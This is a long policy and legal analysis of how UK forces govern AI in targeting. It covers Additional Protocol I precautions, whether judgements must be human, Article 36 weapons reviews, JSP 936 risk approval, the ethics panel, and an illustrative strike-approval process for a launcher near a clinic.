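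Britain also narrowed the Article 50 rule that a person is presumed civilian in case of doubt. It holds that the rule applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect their troops. This makes it easier to act on an uncertain identification, although it would hardly excuse attacking all 19 vehicles on the list in the earlier example if the commander knew how the program worked. Britain made no matching statement about the Article 52 presumption for objects, which the 2011 amendment repeats in almost the treaty's own words.

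Britain's statement about cancelling attacks matters most for weapons that a force cannot recall. Britain accepts the duty only for people with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". Those people need not be senior. At a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, a speaker also linked precautions to authority and practical capability, but saw no reason to limit them to certain levels of command (IIHL, 2021). In its 2011 amendment, the MOD deleted a sentence noting that some states had made statements limiting them in this way.

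Under the British statement, a commander whose weapon has no communications link may have no obligations to meet after launch. Read alone, the statement would let a force avoid the duty to cancel an attack by buying weapons that nobody can stop. The duty to take feasible precautions in choosing a weapon largely prevents this. If the force has a suitable weapon that it can recall, the commander needs a good reason to use one that it cannot.

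### Whether the judgement must be human

The ICRC maintains that the law binds people, so people must make the judgements it requires. In a 2019 paper quoted by Jensen, the ICRC wrote that those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must make "context-specific judgements" about distinction, proportionality and precautions. It applied this to decision-support systems as well as weapons, and wanted them designed and used so that combatants could make these judgements. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aide Memoire on the Law of Armed Conflict*, a short guide for service personnel, also states that the law imposes duties on individuals and gives them rights.

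The ICRC has the stronger argument about who holds the legal duties. A machine cannot owe a legal duty or answer for breaking one, which is why criminal and state responsibility still depend on people and governments. But a person can use a machine to perform a duty. A pilot who must avoid a crowded street may rely on a guided bomb to do so, and the law does not require the pilot to steer it by hand. Showing that someone must verify each target personally therefore requires a further argument.

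Jensen rejects that further argument. He maintains that Article 57 requires an analysis but not human judgement in targeting decisions, and that autonomous systems may one day perform the analysis as well as people or better. People would still have legal duties under his view, because he counts commanders who order autonomous weapons into battle among those who "plan or decide". He judges the weapon by whether its attacks comply with the law. The US Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, took a similar position in 2019. He pointed out that increasing human control "as such" is not an aim of existing treaties, and argued that such control was useful only as a means of complying with the rules.

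This is a fair description of distinction, which the treaty largely expresses as prohibitions on certain results, but it is less convincing for proportionality. Article 57 requires somebody to refrain from deciding to launch an attack if they expect excessive harm, and a commander who has no idea what a weapon will attack or where cannot form much of an expectation. The commander may rely on a machine's estimate of casualties, but still has to decide whether the attack is worth them. The text therefore seems to require a human judgement at the launch, though not necessarily another at each strike.

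An opponent of autonomous weapons could also appeal to Article 1(2), but it is a weak basis for finding an additional ban. It keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that existing agreements do not cover, and the Protocol's rules on attacks already cover attacks by autonomous weapons on land targets.

A more practical view is that the law permits autonomy only within limits of area, time and type of target. No article lists these limits, but they follow from what a commander must do before launch. To verify what a weapon will hit, the commander must know what type of object triggers it, and to estimate civilian harm, the commander must know roughly where and when it will strike. Article 51(4) supports this view by prohibiting weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects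 the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The limits would vary with the setting, so a two-hour search may be acceptable over open sea but even two minutes may be too long over a town.

This is probably the best account of the current law, because it upholds the commander's duties without inventing a rule about approving each strike. It is also close to Britain's position. In 2019 British diplomats told the Geneva negotiations that direct human involvement in every detailed action might not be practical or desirable, and that human control came from safeguards at every stage from a system's development to its use. They also argued that nobody had produced clear evidence that existing law was inadequate. In 2022 the MOD took the view that the law itself requires human involvement. That is compatible with the earlier position, because involvement can include setting limits in advance,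 but Britain has never specified how tight the law requires those limits to be.

Governments do not agree on a stricter rule. According to Jensen, Greece and Germany supported the view that the law requires some human control when a weapon selects and engages targets. He also cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who found no agreement on which level of command must exercise that control. A commander who writes the rules of engagement, one who orders an attack and a soldier who carries it out each exercise a different kind of control. This disagreement makes it hard to argue that state practice has created a customary duty to approve each strike, and is one reason many governments have proposed new law.

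Those who say the law governs results also have a humanitarian argument. Ney expected autonomy to make weapons more accurate and much faster. Jensen concludes that the standard should be the "best application possible" of the law, even if a machine achieves it, because civilians benefit from better decisions. If a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same circumstances, a legal ban on it would be hard to justify to the people it spared.

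The best reply comes from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes. A program must learn from precise examples, but the law uses deliberately vague terms such as "excessive", so there may be no correct way to label those examples. The vagueness leaves room for expert judgement and lets others challenge a commander's decision later by asking for reasons. Jensen replies that such difficulties are technological and conceptual, and do not make autonomous weapons unlawful. He is right that they do not amount to a ban, but anyone who claims that a machine applies the rule of proportionality better than people do needs a way to measure this, and there is no agreed set of right answers to measure against. Better software since 2020 has not changed that. The claim is easier to test for distinction, because observers can often establish afterwards whether a target was a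 radar or an ambulance.

### How much one attack can cover

The effect of a rule that requires judgement before an attack depends on what counts as one attack. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". It does not limit how long an attack may last, how large an area it may cover or how many objects it may strike. This hardly matters for a rifle shot. But if a crew decides once to launch several munitions, which then strike four radars over the next two hours, that could count as either one attack or four.

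If the four strikes count as one attack, the commander can verify the type of target and weigh the expected harm once, before launch. If they count as four attacks, each needs its own verification and proportionality assessment. On the ICRC's view, a person would then have to be involved much closer to each strike. Jensen's view would still allow a machine to do both, so counting four attacks does not by itself require a human to be involved in each one.

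Military practice gives some support to the broader interpretation, since forces often plan many strikes together. Britain declared on ratification that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage anticipated from "the attack considered as a whole", rather than from isolated parts of it. The UK Ministry of Defence's manual explains that an attack may involve several co-ordinated actions, some of which cause more incidental damage than others. Destroying four radars might open a route for aircraft even if destroying only one would achieve little, so it would be artificial to assess each strike in isolation.

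But the British statement concerns how to assess military advantage, and does not imply that checking one target is enough to verify the other three. Under the manual, being part of a larger attack also does not excuse an "entirely gratuitous and unnecessary action". If destroying three radars on empty hills would be enough to open the route, a commander cannot use the value of the whole operation to justify hitting a fourth beside a block of flats.

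Other parts of the Protocol support a narrower interpretation. Article 51(4) requires an attacker to direct an attack at "a specific military objective", and an approval to strike any radar that switches on during an afternoon is not very specific. Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. A loitering munition does not quite do this, because it aims at one radar at a time. But a commander who approves strikes on every radar emitter in a town, without considering what surrounds each one, comes close to the kind of decision the rule was meant to prevent.

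A commander also cannot solve the problem by calling the whole search area the target. Britain declared that a specific area of land may be a military objective, but only if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage. A mountain pass might qualify, but the possibility that a district contains radars is not enough to make the whole district a military objective.

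The campaign group Article 36 accepted in 2013 that one attack might include several target objects, and no clear legal limit on what counts as one attack has emerged since. A workable test would be whether the person deciding to launch knew enough to judge each later strike, at least in general terms. Strikes on three radars on known hilltops within half an hour could pass. An open-ended search for unknown emitters across a populated region would fail, even if the order described it as one attack.

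### A two-hour search for radars

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars hidden in a rural area 20 kilometres across. At 10:00 the crew launches a loitering munition that will search for two hours and dive into any emitter matching its target profile. The Israeli Harpy NG can stay in the air for much longer, up to nine hours according to an article that Jensen quotes. Intelligence reports indicate that most villagers have left. At 10:50 thirty people fleeing along the main road stop to rest beside a wood where the enemy has parked a radar lorry. At 11:15 the radar switches on, and the munition dives at the lorry.

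The commander should have done most of the legal work before 10:00. An air-defence radar is a military objective by its nature, but airports and weather stations use radar too, so the commander has to find out whether the target profile excludes those radars and how reliably. Then he or she must estimate the civilian harm across the full two hours. If refugees have been using that road every morning, the commander should expect them even if the road is empty at launch.

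Feasible precautions might include excluding a strip on either side of the road, cutting the search to 30 minutes or waiting until night. If the crew also has a munition with a camera and a link to an operator, the commander's duty to choose weapons carefully is a strong reason to use it. A warning would probably defeat the purpose of the attack, because the radar crews would keep their equipment switched off. The UK Ministry of Defence's manual does not require a warning where surprise is crucial to the operation's success.

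If the munition has a working link, legal duties continue after launch. Suppose a surveillance drone spots the families at 10:55 and its operator tells the commander. The commander, who has the authority and practical ability to divert the munition, must now reconsider the attack. The presence of civilians does not automatically make the strike unlawful, but if killing them would be excessive in relation to the advantage of destroying one radar, the commander must call it off or redirect the munition. The manual includes a precedent from the 1999 Kosovo conflict, in which a pilot who had launched a weapon at a radar site noticed that it was close to a church and steered the weapon into a wood, where it exploded harmlessly.

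The answer changes if the enemy has jammed the link. The commander still has authority to cancel but no practical way to do it, so on the British interpretation the duty to cancel does not apply. The strike could then be lawful even though it kills the families, if the decision at 10:00 was sound. But jamming is common around air defences, and a commander who had good reason to expect it should have planned the strike assuming that nobody could recall the munition.

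The treaty is less clear about what happens when nobody is watching. Article 57(2)(b) applies when "it becomes apparent" that an attack would be unlawful, but it does not specify to whom. A munition that detects only radar signals would not detect anything unusual about the wood. If it also had a camera, and its software had detected people but had no instruction to abort, one could argue that the facts were apparent to the system although no person knew them. If only people can hold duties, nobody has failed to cancel the attack, and any breach must lie in the decision to send the munition out with that software. A commander who had a spare surveillance drone and saw no need to use it may also have breached the duty of constant care.

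None of this required an operator to approve the dive at 11:15. Requiring approval would have helped the families only if the operator could see them. An operator whose screen showed only a matching radar signal would probably have approved the dive.

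## Checks before a system enters service

A British weapon that contains AI has to pass two checks before anyone uses it in combat. In an Article 36 review, lawyers consider whether international law would prohibit the weapon. Under JSP 936, the MOD's internal policy on AI, project teams assess the harm a system might do and senior people decide whether to accept the risk. Both checks are largely private. Software that only recommends targets has to comply with JSP 936, but it may not need the legal review.

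### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds it, would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The duty covers foreign weapons as well as domestic ones, so Britain cannot simply rely on the American view of an American missile. The treaty does not specify who should carry out the review or how, and the state does not have to publish the result.

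In Britain, military lawyers review weapons at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the MOD's think tank in Shrivenham, according to a short guide from the ministry in 2016. They need a description of the weapon, its intended use and any test results. The MOD's manual on the law of armed conflict says that lawyers first consider a weapon as a concept and return to it as it moves towards purchase. An early objection is cheaper to deal with because engineers can still change the design.

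The lawyers ask whether a treaty specifically bans or restricts the weapon, and whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering. They ask whether forces can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. They also consider severe damage to the natural environment and likely changes in the law.

Whether forces can direct an artillery shell at a target depends mostly on its accuracy, which engineers can measure on a range. For an autonomous weapon, it also depends on what the software recognises and what else is near the targets. The lawyers therefore need to know the target profile, the error rates and the limits that operators can set. Some of this evidence should come from JSP 936, in which the Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse how they have divided tasks between people and software, partly to support legal reviews.

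At the end of a review, the lawyers may find no legal objection, object to the weapon altogether, or accept it only for certain uses. For example, they might accept a radar-hunting munition for use at sea but not over towns. Their findings inform the instructions for using each system, so any conditions they set should reach the crew. But the MOD does not publish individual reviews, so the public cannot see those conditions or how good the test evidence was.

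The standard that the software should meet is also unclear. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, by the Exeter academics Sari and Evans (2026), considers how a machine might verify targets for a commander. Its developers would have to express the certainty that the law expects as a number, but there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The MOD therefore has to decide what it thinks the law requires before it can set a performance standard. Until it does, it cannot judge whether software that identifies 90 per cent of vehicles correctly in a test has passed.

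The review may also come too late. Companies now develop much military AI on their own initiative, and the treaty binds states rather than companies. Sari and Evans warned that the MOD could be offered a finished product with serious legal problems, and would then have to either pay for an expensive redesign or risk breaking the law by using it. They wanted the ministry to tell companies early what the law requires. This would help, because lawyers can't review a system from the concept stage if they first see it when it is already for sale.

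### When the software changes

A rifle changes little in the ten years after it passes its review, but engineers may retrain a weapon's software every month. Suppose lawyers rely on summer tests to accept a munition that recognises rocket launchers. Before winter, engineers retrain its software on pictures taken in snow. The munition now finds more launchers in snow, but it also starts to mistake snow-covered farm trailers for launchers. Its warhead and motor are unchanged, yet it may no longer distinguish military targets from civilian objects well enough.

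Performance can also decline without an update. If the enemy starts hiding launchers under a different kind of netting, the software's training no longer matches the images from its cameras. Since nobody has modified the weapon, there is no obvious reason to repeat the legal review.

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not define how much change makes a weapon new. Lawyers could review every update, but this might delay a correction that would protect civilians. More practically, they could record in the original review which facts the approval depended on, such as the rate of false identifications and the type of terrain, and require another review if an update altered any of them. This would work less well for software that keeps learning during an operation, because each copy might come to behave differently. The lawyers could reasonably insist that such software stop learning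 before a mission or learn only within limits that engineers have tested.

In JSP 936, the MOD deals with changes mainly through testing. After an update, teams must test the software's existing abilities as well as its new ones, because a program can lose one ability while learning another. This would reveal the problem with the farm trailers if the teams included them in the tests. Teams must also monitor the system's performance in use and check that it is still operating in the conditions for which they approved it.

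The public text is less specific about when teams must seek further legal advice. They must seek it at the start of an AI project and "at any relevant stages" afterwards. They must also repeat the ethical risk assessment when material changes to a project's scope or outputs suggest that the overall risk has changed. Both requirements depend on someone on the project noticing that a change matters, and the engineers who made it may regard it as routine.

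### Whether target recommendations need a review

A decision-support system is not a weapon, so it requires an Article 36 review only if it counts as a "means or method of warfare". Sari and Evans examined a closely related question about a fictional system from training cards that Dstl, the MOD's research laboratory, helped to develop. In the scenario, a commander follows the system's recommendation and orders an urgent strike, but the system had relied on flawed data or analysis about civilian movements, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm.

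They asked whether this system was a means or method of attack. That phrase concerns the duty to take precautions, not Article 36, but much of their reasoning could apply to both. They concluded that the system was not a means of attack because the weapon could work without it. A method of attack is a way of using weapons, such as aerial bombardment. They thought that software that only informs a commander's decision would not qualify, any more than a computer used to prepare briefing slides would. But there would be a reasonable case for calling the software a method if it nominated targets and other forces struck them without anyone making a further decision.

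On this reasoning, the same program might need a review in a headquarters that sends its list of targets straight to the artillery, but not in one where an officer considers each target first. The distinction makes sense in principle, because the first headquarters has automated the decision to attack. But a headquarters could give the officer five seconds per target and still claim that a person decides. Whether the program needs a review would then depend on a step that might make little difference to what the artillery hits.

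The MOD would do well to review any software that identifies or ranks targets or estimates civilian harm, even if Article 36 does not clearly require this. If lawyers examine only the missile, they may miss the part of the process most likely to send it to the wrong place. Limiting the reviews to these kinds of software would largely meet the objection that almost everything in a headquarters, including maps and radios, influences an attack.

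The three paragraphs on law in the MOD's JSP 936 leave the question open. In June 2026, Sari and Evans were still urging Britain to formulate a national position on how the law of armed conflict applies to military AI. A team developing targeting software must still seek legal advice, because the MOD requires it for every AI project. But that advice need not amount to a weapons review, and it may also have to cover privacy, procurement and employment law.

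### What JSP 936 requires of a project

JSP 936 covers much more than weapons. The Ministry of Defence also applies it to software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures, tools that suggest courses of action to commanders, and language models that help with human resources. It excludes predictive text on commercial phones and common office tools where the risk is low. The requirements apply from the first idea for a system until its disposal. Teams with older AI have to comply as far as possible.

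The policy rests on the five ethical principles that the MOD adopted in 2022, which JSP 936 turns into tasks for project teams.

| Principle | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess the effects on each group |
| Responsibility | Establish who is accountable for the system and how people will control it throughout its life |
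| Understanding | Work out what designers, operators and others need to know about the system in order to use it responsibly |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Look for unwanted bias in the data, algorithms and models, and reduce any harm it may cause |
| Reliability | Show that the system works, copes with unexpected inputs and resists attack |

The responsibility principle contains the main requirement on human involvement. For every agreed use of a system, the team must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable, and must review these arrangements if the use changes. For example, the team might approve a munition to search for warships in open sea, with a person setting only the area and time. Before anyone used it near a fishing port, the team would have to reconsider whether those limits still gave people enough control.

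The Ministry of Defence says in a footnote that human involvement in an autonomous system has to achieve meaningful human control over its "operation and effects". This is a higher standard than the word "involvement" suggests, because a person who presses a button without being able to influence what happens would be involved but would not meet it.

Teams must also define the conditions in which the AI is supposed to work, known as its operational design domain. For targeting software, these might include the terrain, the weather and the quality of the camera. Teams must constrain what the system does, for instance by limiting where, when or how it operates. Setting parameters, one of the MOD's two examples of human control, is therefore part of engineering a system as well as something a commander does before an attack.

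Teams that use machine learning must keep three sets of data separate. The software learns from the first, the developers use the second to see whether it has learned enough, and an independent team uses the third to check the result. Otherwise, the software might do well only because the developers had already used the test data to build it. The tests must cover unusual but realistic cases and the limits of the conditions the system is designed for. They must also show that the system behaves safely outside those conditions. For example, a munition designed for clear weather might have to abandon its search in thick fog.

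The MOD has to rely heavily on testing because it accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual output. It maintains that teams can still understand the overall risk and judge whether a system is worth using. This is reasonable when deciding whether to buy a system, but less helpful to a commander assessing one surprising identification, because an overall error rate does not show whether that identification is wrong.

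The MOD calls training critical to helping users understand a system's limits and trust it to the right degree. It considers it essential that training include unusual cases that strain both the people and the software. Staff must be trained and supervised until they are competent. However, in November 2024 the MOD had no set competency profiles for AI roles, so organisations could interpret "competent" differently.

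JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, some of the steps most relevant to targeting. When AI supports an important or risky decision, an expert "should" make additional checks on its output. When software advises an operator, teams "should" also identify other sources of information. A hurried headquarters could therefore skip the expert's check without breaking a compulsory rule of JSP 936, although the commander might still break the law by failing to take a feasible precaution.

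A team that cannot meet a requirement, even a compulsory one, can adapt the policy, provided that it assesses and manages the extra risk. The MOD called the policy in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the tools that teams needed were still in development. This flexibility may be sensible for a new field, but it is an important difference from the legal review, because the MOD cannot adapt a treaty to suit a project.

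### Who approves the risk

Each of the MOD's major organisations, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to make sure its AI projects have suitable ethical checks and clear lines of responsibility. When a system passes from developers to users, the receiving RAISO must understand and accept the risk. The organisation's executive board must also send an annual statement of ethical assurance, supported by evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

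The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on these officers' work. Every major organisation had appointed one by then, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. It is less clear how much power they have. RAISOs work for the organisations whose projects they oversee, and may find it difficult to stop something that their leaders want. The MOD recommends independent ethics assurance for large projects and those with significant ethical risk, but does not require it.

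Project teams grade the ethical risk of each use of AI by how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. The grade determines who must approve that use.

| Grade of risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A body overseeing the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

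Ministers therefore do not approve every AI weapon. The MOD gives "special attention" to AI in kinetic effects, meaning the physical use of force, and to novel or contentious applications. But teams must refer such projects to the MOD's central AI policy unit only if the risk is high enough. If the Army judged that a new munition posed a moderate ethical risk, it could approve that risk itself, although the project might still need central approval because of its cost.

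The MOD tells teams to grade a project by its residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". Suppose a munition often mistakes civilian lorries for launchers, but an operator can reject the error. The risk might be severe without the operator and moderate with one. If the team assumes that the operator will catch nearly every mistake, approval stays within the Army. But the operator may be tired, or may be supervising ten munitions at once. A weak safeguard would then have lowered both the grade and the seniority of the person who had to approve the project.

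Using residual risk makes sense because almost any missile would be rated critical without safeguards, and sending every decision to ministers would leave them little time for the difficult ones. But the method works only if teams test the safeguard as carefully as the software, with operators under realistic pressure.

The RAISO must also make sure that someone identifies and manages any trade-off between ethical risk and military effectiveness. This allows the organisation to accept more risk to gain an advantage, within limits. When severe harm is occurring or there is a catastrophic risk, the organisation must halt development or use until it can manage the risk. It must also withdraw any operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until people at the right level have reviewed it.

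The public cannot see exactly how teams choose between grades, because the MOD left the risk framework to Part 2 of JSP 936. In November 2024 it still planned to develop Part 2 "over the course of 2024". It had already circulated preliminary guidance internally, including the risk framework, assurance questions and advice on the RAISO's role, and intended to test this guidance on real projects before including it in a digital Part 2. Version 1.1 of Part 1, the published policy at the time, had the same three paragraphs on law that Sari and Evans criticised in June 2026.

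### Why there is no list of acceptable systems

In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) describes its policy as "grounded in the importance of meaningful human control", which people exercise "through context-appropriate human involvement". It does not list which systems meet this standard and which fail. The MOD considers such a list impossible because compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and because a team could implement the same idea well or badly and make the decisive mistake at any point in the system's life.

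The munition that searches for launchers might be acceptable in a desert if it had a tight boundary, a short time limit and well-tested software, but it might be unacceptable anywhere if it had no boundary. Putting "loitering munitions" on either list would therefore be wrong for one of these cases.

The MOD also accepts that some ideas might be impossible to implement safely and ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that a given idea could succeed if the team followed its process. If a design lacks meaningful human control, the MOD expects that the team can modify the system or the arrangements around it, for example by adding a communications link or having a second officer check the targets. The MOD has little apparent basis for such confidence about ideas that nobody has yet proposed. The assumption could also influence a project, because a team that has spent years on a weapon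 may prefer to modify it again rather than admit that the idea was bad.

The argument against a list is strongest when the list would cover broad types of equipment. The MOD could still rule out particular uses, such as letting a munition identify and attack people in a town without anyone approving the strike. Such a rule would describe how and where forces use a weapon, which is what the MOD considers important, and would give MPs a specific commitment to check. If better technology later made a prohibited use safe, the MOD could change its policy and explain why.

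### Human involvement from design to debriefing

Dstl researchers have described in more detail what it might mean to involve people throughout a system's life. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, drew on four years of work by a NATO research group. Their 2024 paper does not represent MOD policy. In the account they use, a person has more control over an AI system to the extent that he or she:

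- has a free choice between the possible courses of action
- can change the system's behaviour, either at the time or by setting limits in advance
- has enough time to decide and intervene
- understands the situation
- understands what the system is doing and why
- can predict how it will behave in its surroundings

These are matters of degree, and a system may do well on some but badly on others. For example, an operator may have an excellent view of a village and a button that stops the attack, but only two seconds to press it.

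The researchers wanted teams to turn these conditions into requirements at the design stage. They suggested, for instance, requiring a system to give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour and act. Each project would replace "sufficient" with a figure and test it. For the munition that searches for launchers, designers might specify 20 seconds and include a way to limit the search area. If they leave these features out, a commander may be unable to add them later.

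The researchers recommended testing human control as well as the software. Testers might ask trained operators to use the munition in a simulation, with refugees appearing on a road halfway through. If most operators failed to stop the attack in time, the 20 seconds would not be enough, even if the software recognised every launcher. The researchers also placed the Article 36 review and other legal and ethical reviews before deployment.

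Before a mission, commanders and operators would learn the system's limits in the place where they would use it. Commanders would then restrict where and when it could operate and what it could do, and could set conditions for aborting. During the mission, a person might supervise the system or rely on those restrictions. Afterwards, the force would examine whether people had really been in control and report any problems to the designers. This review is easy to neglect, but it could reveal that operators routinely ignore a warning that worked well in the laboratory.

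Boardman and McNeish wrote that real-time supervision may also be impossible if there are too many systems for people to watch or a situation is too complicated for anyone to follow. People may then be able to exercise control only in advance, and they would have to plan for legal and moral problems as well as technical ones. The team behind the launcher-hunting munition would have to decide beforehand what it should do if it detected people beside a launcher.

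One objection is that a designer cannot decide whether an attack is lawful. An engineer who sets the munition's abort conditions in 2024 does not know that a family will shelter beside a launcher in 2027. Additional Protocol I places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and the engineer does neither. Sari and Evans noted that some lawyers go further and argue that people must always determine whether an attack is lawful.

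One reply is that a decision at the time of attack may give people less control than it appears to. Boardman and McNeish cited Umbrello, a researcher who argues that control over design is more stringent than control during use, because an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system behaves as it does. They also discussed "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy its policy but does not give them enough time, knowledge or power to affect the outcome. Sari and Evans thought commanders could rely on developers, testers and trainers, and did not have to test a system themselves.

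This is a good argument for careful design, but each attack still needs its own decision. Designers can measure things that stay much the same from one attack to the next, such as how often the software mistakes a farm trailer for a launcher. They cannot know whether refugees will be using a particular road on the morning of an attack, or how much the commander will need to destroy a particular launcher, so the commander has to judge those things before launch.

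Conditions may also change faster than the checks can be repeated. Boardman and McNeish expected that forces would sometimes have to reassess human control quickly during an operation, which they thought would be challenging but necessary. They also warned that people may control each system individually but lose control when several work together. For example, one program might find a vehicle, another rank it as urgent, and a third assign a missile to it, each having passed its own tests. If the ranking program treats an uncertain identification as fact, the vehicle could become an urgent target. Checks on individual products would miss this, so the danger is greater in programmes such as the Digital Targeting Web, which connect many systems.

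### Outside advice

Since 2021 the Ministry of Defence has had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society. The panel advises on and challenges the ministry's principles, policies and frameworks, and the ministry says it meets several times a year. It has no power to make decisions, so it cannot stop a weapon from entering service.

Campaigners doubted that it was critical enough. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) described a discussion in which one member argued that the MOD's ethical principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK replied that principles which never prevent unethical conduct would be pointless. JSP 936 has since given the principles some force by requiring organisations to halt systems that pose unacceptable risks. But the MOD applies that rule to itself, so outside critics are still useful.

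The panel's meetings became infrequent. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the panel met on 19 February 2025, chaired by the second permanent secretary. Those attending included professors from Oxford and Portsmouth and a senior technologist from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. The next meeting, the panel's eleventh, was more than nine months later, on 4 December. The ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record that its chief scientific adviser chaired the meeting and emphasised the value of external challenge. An official then described significant changes in defence since February, including the Strategic Defence Review and a reorganisation of the ministry.

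The December meeting was reportedly the panel's last, and its successor had reportedly not met by November 2026. If so, the MOD had no functioning ethics panel for most of the year in which it was due to review JSP 936. It could still consult experts in other ways, as it did in its February review of the regulations for uncrewed systems. But officials choose the questions in a consultation, whereas a standing panel can return to an awkward subject at its next meeting.

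## Who may approve a British strike

For a planned British strike, intelligence staff, lawyers, officials and weapons specialists examine the target before a commander approves or refuses the attack. Ministers decide how much authority that commander has, and keep some decisions for themselves. Software can now help with several of these steps, but the process dates from before modern AI. The MOD keeps parts of the process secret.

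### What the MOD has made public

The MOD's targeting policy is Joint Service Publication 900 (JSP 900). UKPOL's *David Anderson* (2016) reproduces a reply by Penny Mordaunt, then minister for the armed forces, to a question of 19 February 2016. She said that the second edition, of September 2015, contained direction on targeting and guidance on processes and best practice. It replaced a 2005 policy that dealt mainly with lethal attacks, and it also covers non-lethal action.

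The public can read only a redacted version of JSP 900. Ceri Gibbons, who was worried about drone strikes, requested the 2015 edition in 2018. The MOD at first refused to release any of it, then released a redacted version, and Gibbons appealed for the rest. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Ceri Gibbons v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2024), an MOD official testified that the missing passages described tactics and procedures still in use, the forces' targeting capabilities, and a template for the directives that govern targeting in an operation. He said they contained no exceptions to the principles in the published text, which requires operations to comply with international law. The tribunal questioned him about the withheld material in a closed session and dismissed the appeal. The Information Commissioner had already upheld similar redactions to the fifth edition in *Ministry of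 Defence* (2023).

NATO is more open and publishes a targeting guide for commanders and their staffs, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), known as AJP-3.9. A foreword to the previous edition told readers to use the doctrine together with JSP 900 for British national operations. AJP-3.9 requires a legal assessment before any engagement, because calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack.

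The directive for each operation, rather than either document, determines who may approve a given strike. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, describes a Targeting and Effects Directive that defines the permitted targets and specifies who can take which decisions. Rules of engagement set out when forces may attack, and commanders also receive guidance on when a risk to civilians requires approval. The government does not normally publish these documents while an operation is under way.

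### A launcher near a clinic

Suppose British forces are fighting in eastern Europe. On Monday morning, satellite pictures show a vehicle under netting in a village, 80 metres from a clinic. It appears to be a missile launcher under repair, so the staff have about a day to plan. The ranks, times and casualty figures in this example are illustrative, since the real ones vary and are often secret.

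An intelligence analyst first decides whether to report the vehicle (decision 1). An analyst who takes it for a farm lorry may leave it out, and nobody later in the process would know there had been a choice. If software scans the pictures and shows the analyst only the vehicles most likely to be launchers, it makes part of this selection.

Targeting staff then decide whether to nominate the launcher (decision 2). They record what it is, where it is, what it does and why it matters, and can reject it if destroying it would not serve the commander's plan. In NATO's system, it stays on a list of candidates until a validation board considers it. The board may refuse to validate it or put it on a list of restricted targets, which forces can attack only under certain conditions (decision 3). The clinic should already be on the no-strike list.

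Next, an intelligence officer has to confirm that the vehicle is a launcher (decision 4). The Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026) summarises an independent consultant's review of how British forces protect civilians. The consultant found that the forces require positive identification, watch targets persistently and study the "pattern of life", meaning who comes and goes and when. In the village, the officer could refuse to confirm the target until a drone has shown what is under the netting.

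A mistake at this stage can go uncorrected through all the later ones. *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee* (Breeze, 2023) described a 2010 strike in Takhar, Afghanistan. American forces were tracking a phone that analysts believed a Taliban leader was using under the name Zabet Amanullah. The strike hit an election convoy carrying a man whose real name was Zabet Amanullah, and a local official reported ten deaths. The international force maintained that it had hit the right man, but Breeze, a lawyer at the University of Birmingham, wrote that everyone who investigated had concluded that two people had been confused with each other. Once the name was on the target list, the operators thought the question of identity was settled. An internet search could have shown them that Amanullah had led a public life.

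Two advisers must also take part. A legal adviser considers whether attacking the launcher would be lawful, including whether the harm to people at the clinic would be excessive (decision 5). A policy adviser considers whether the attack is within the limits that ministers have set (decision 6). Either can refuse to endorse the attack, but the commander still makes the decision. A commander who ignored a lawyer's objection would find it hard to defend the attack later.

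The lawyer needs an estimate of civilian harm. According to the Ministry of Defence, British specialists cautiously apply methods adapted from American ones, with national restrictions. They can commission further modelling of the worst case. In the village, a specialist might estimate that a large bomb at midday could kill 12 people in the clinic. The specialist can refuse to give a figure if the only information about who uses the building is a month old (decision 7). The commander still has to decide whether 12 deaths would be acceptable.

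A weapons specialist can rule out the large bomb and suggest a small missile instead, fired at three in the morning, when only a night nurse and two patients are in the clinic (decision 8). The harm specialist must then make a new estimate, because the weapon and the number of people nearby have changed. Suppose the new estimate is broken windows but no deaths. The staff could also consider a non-lethal attack. Tollast and colleagues give the example of jamming a headquarters near civilians instead of bombing it, though jamming would do little to a launcher that is already out of action.

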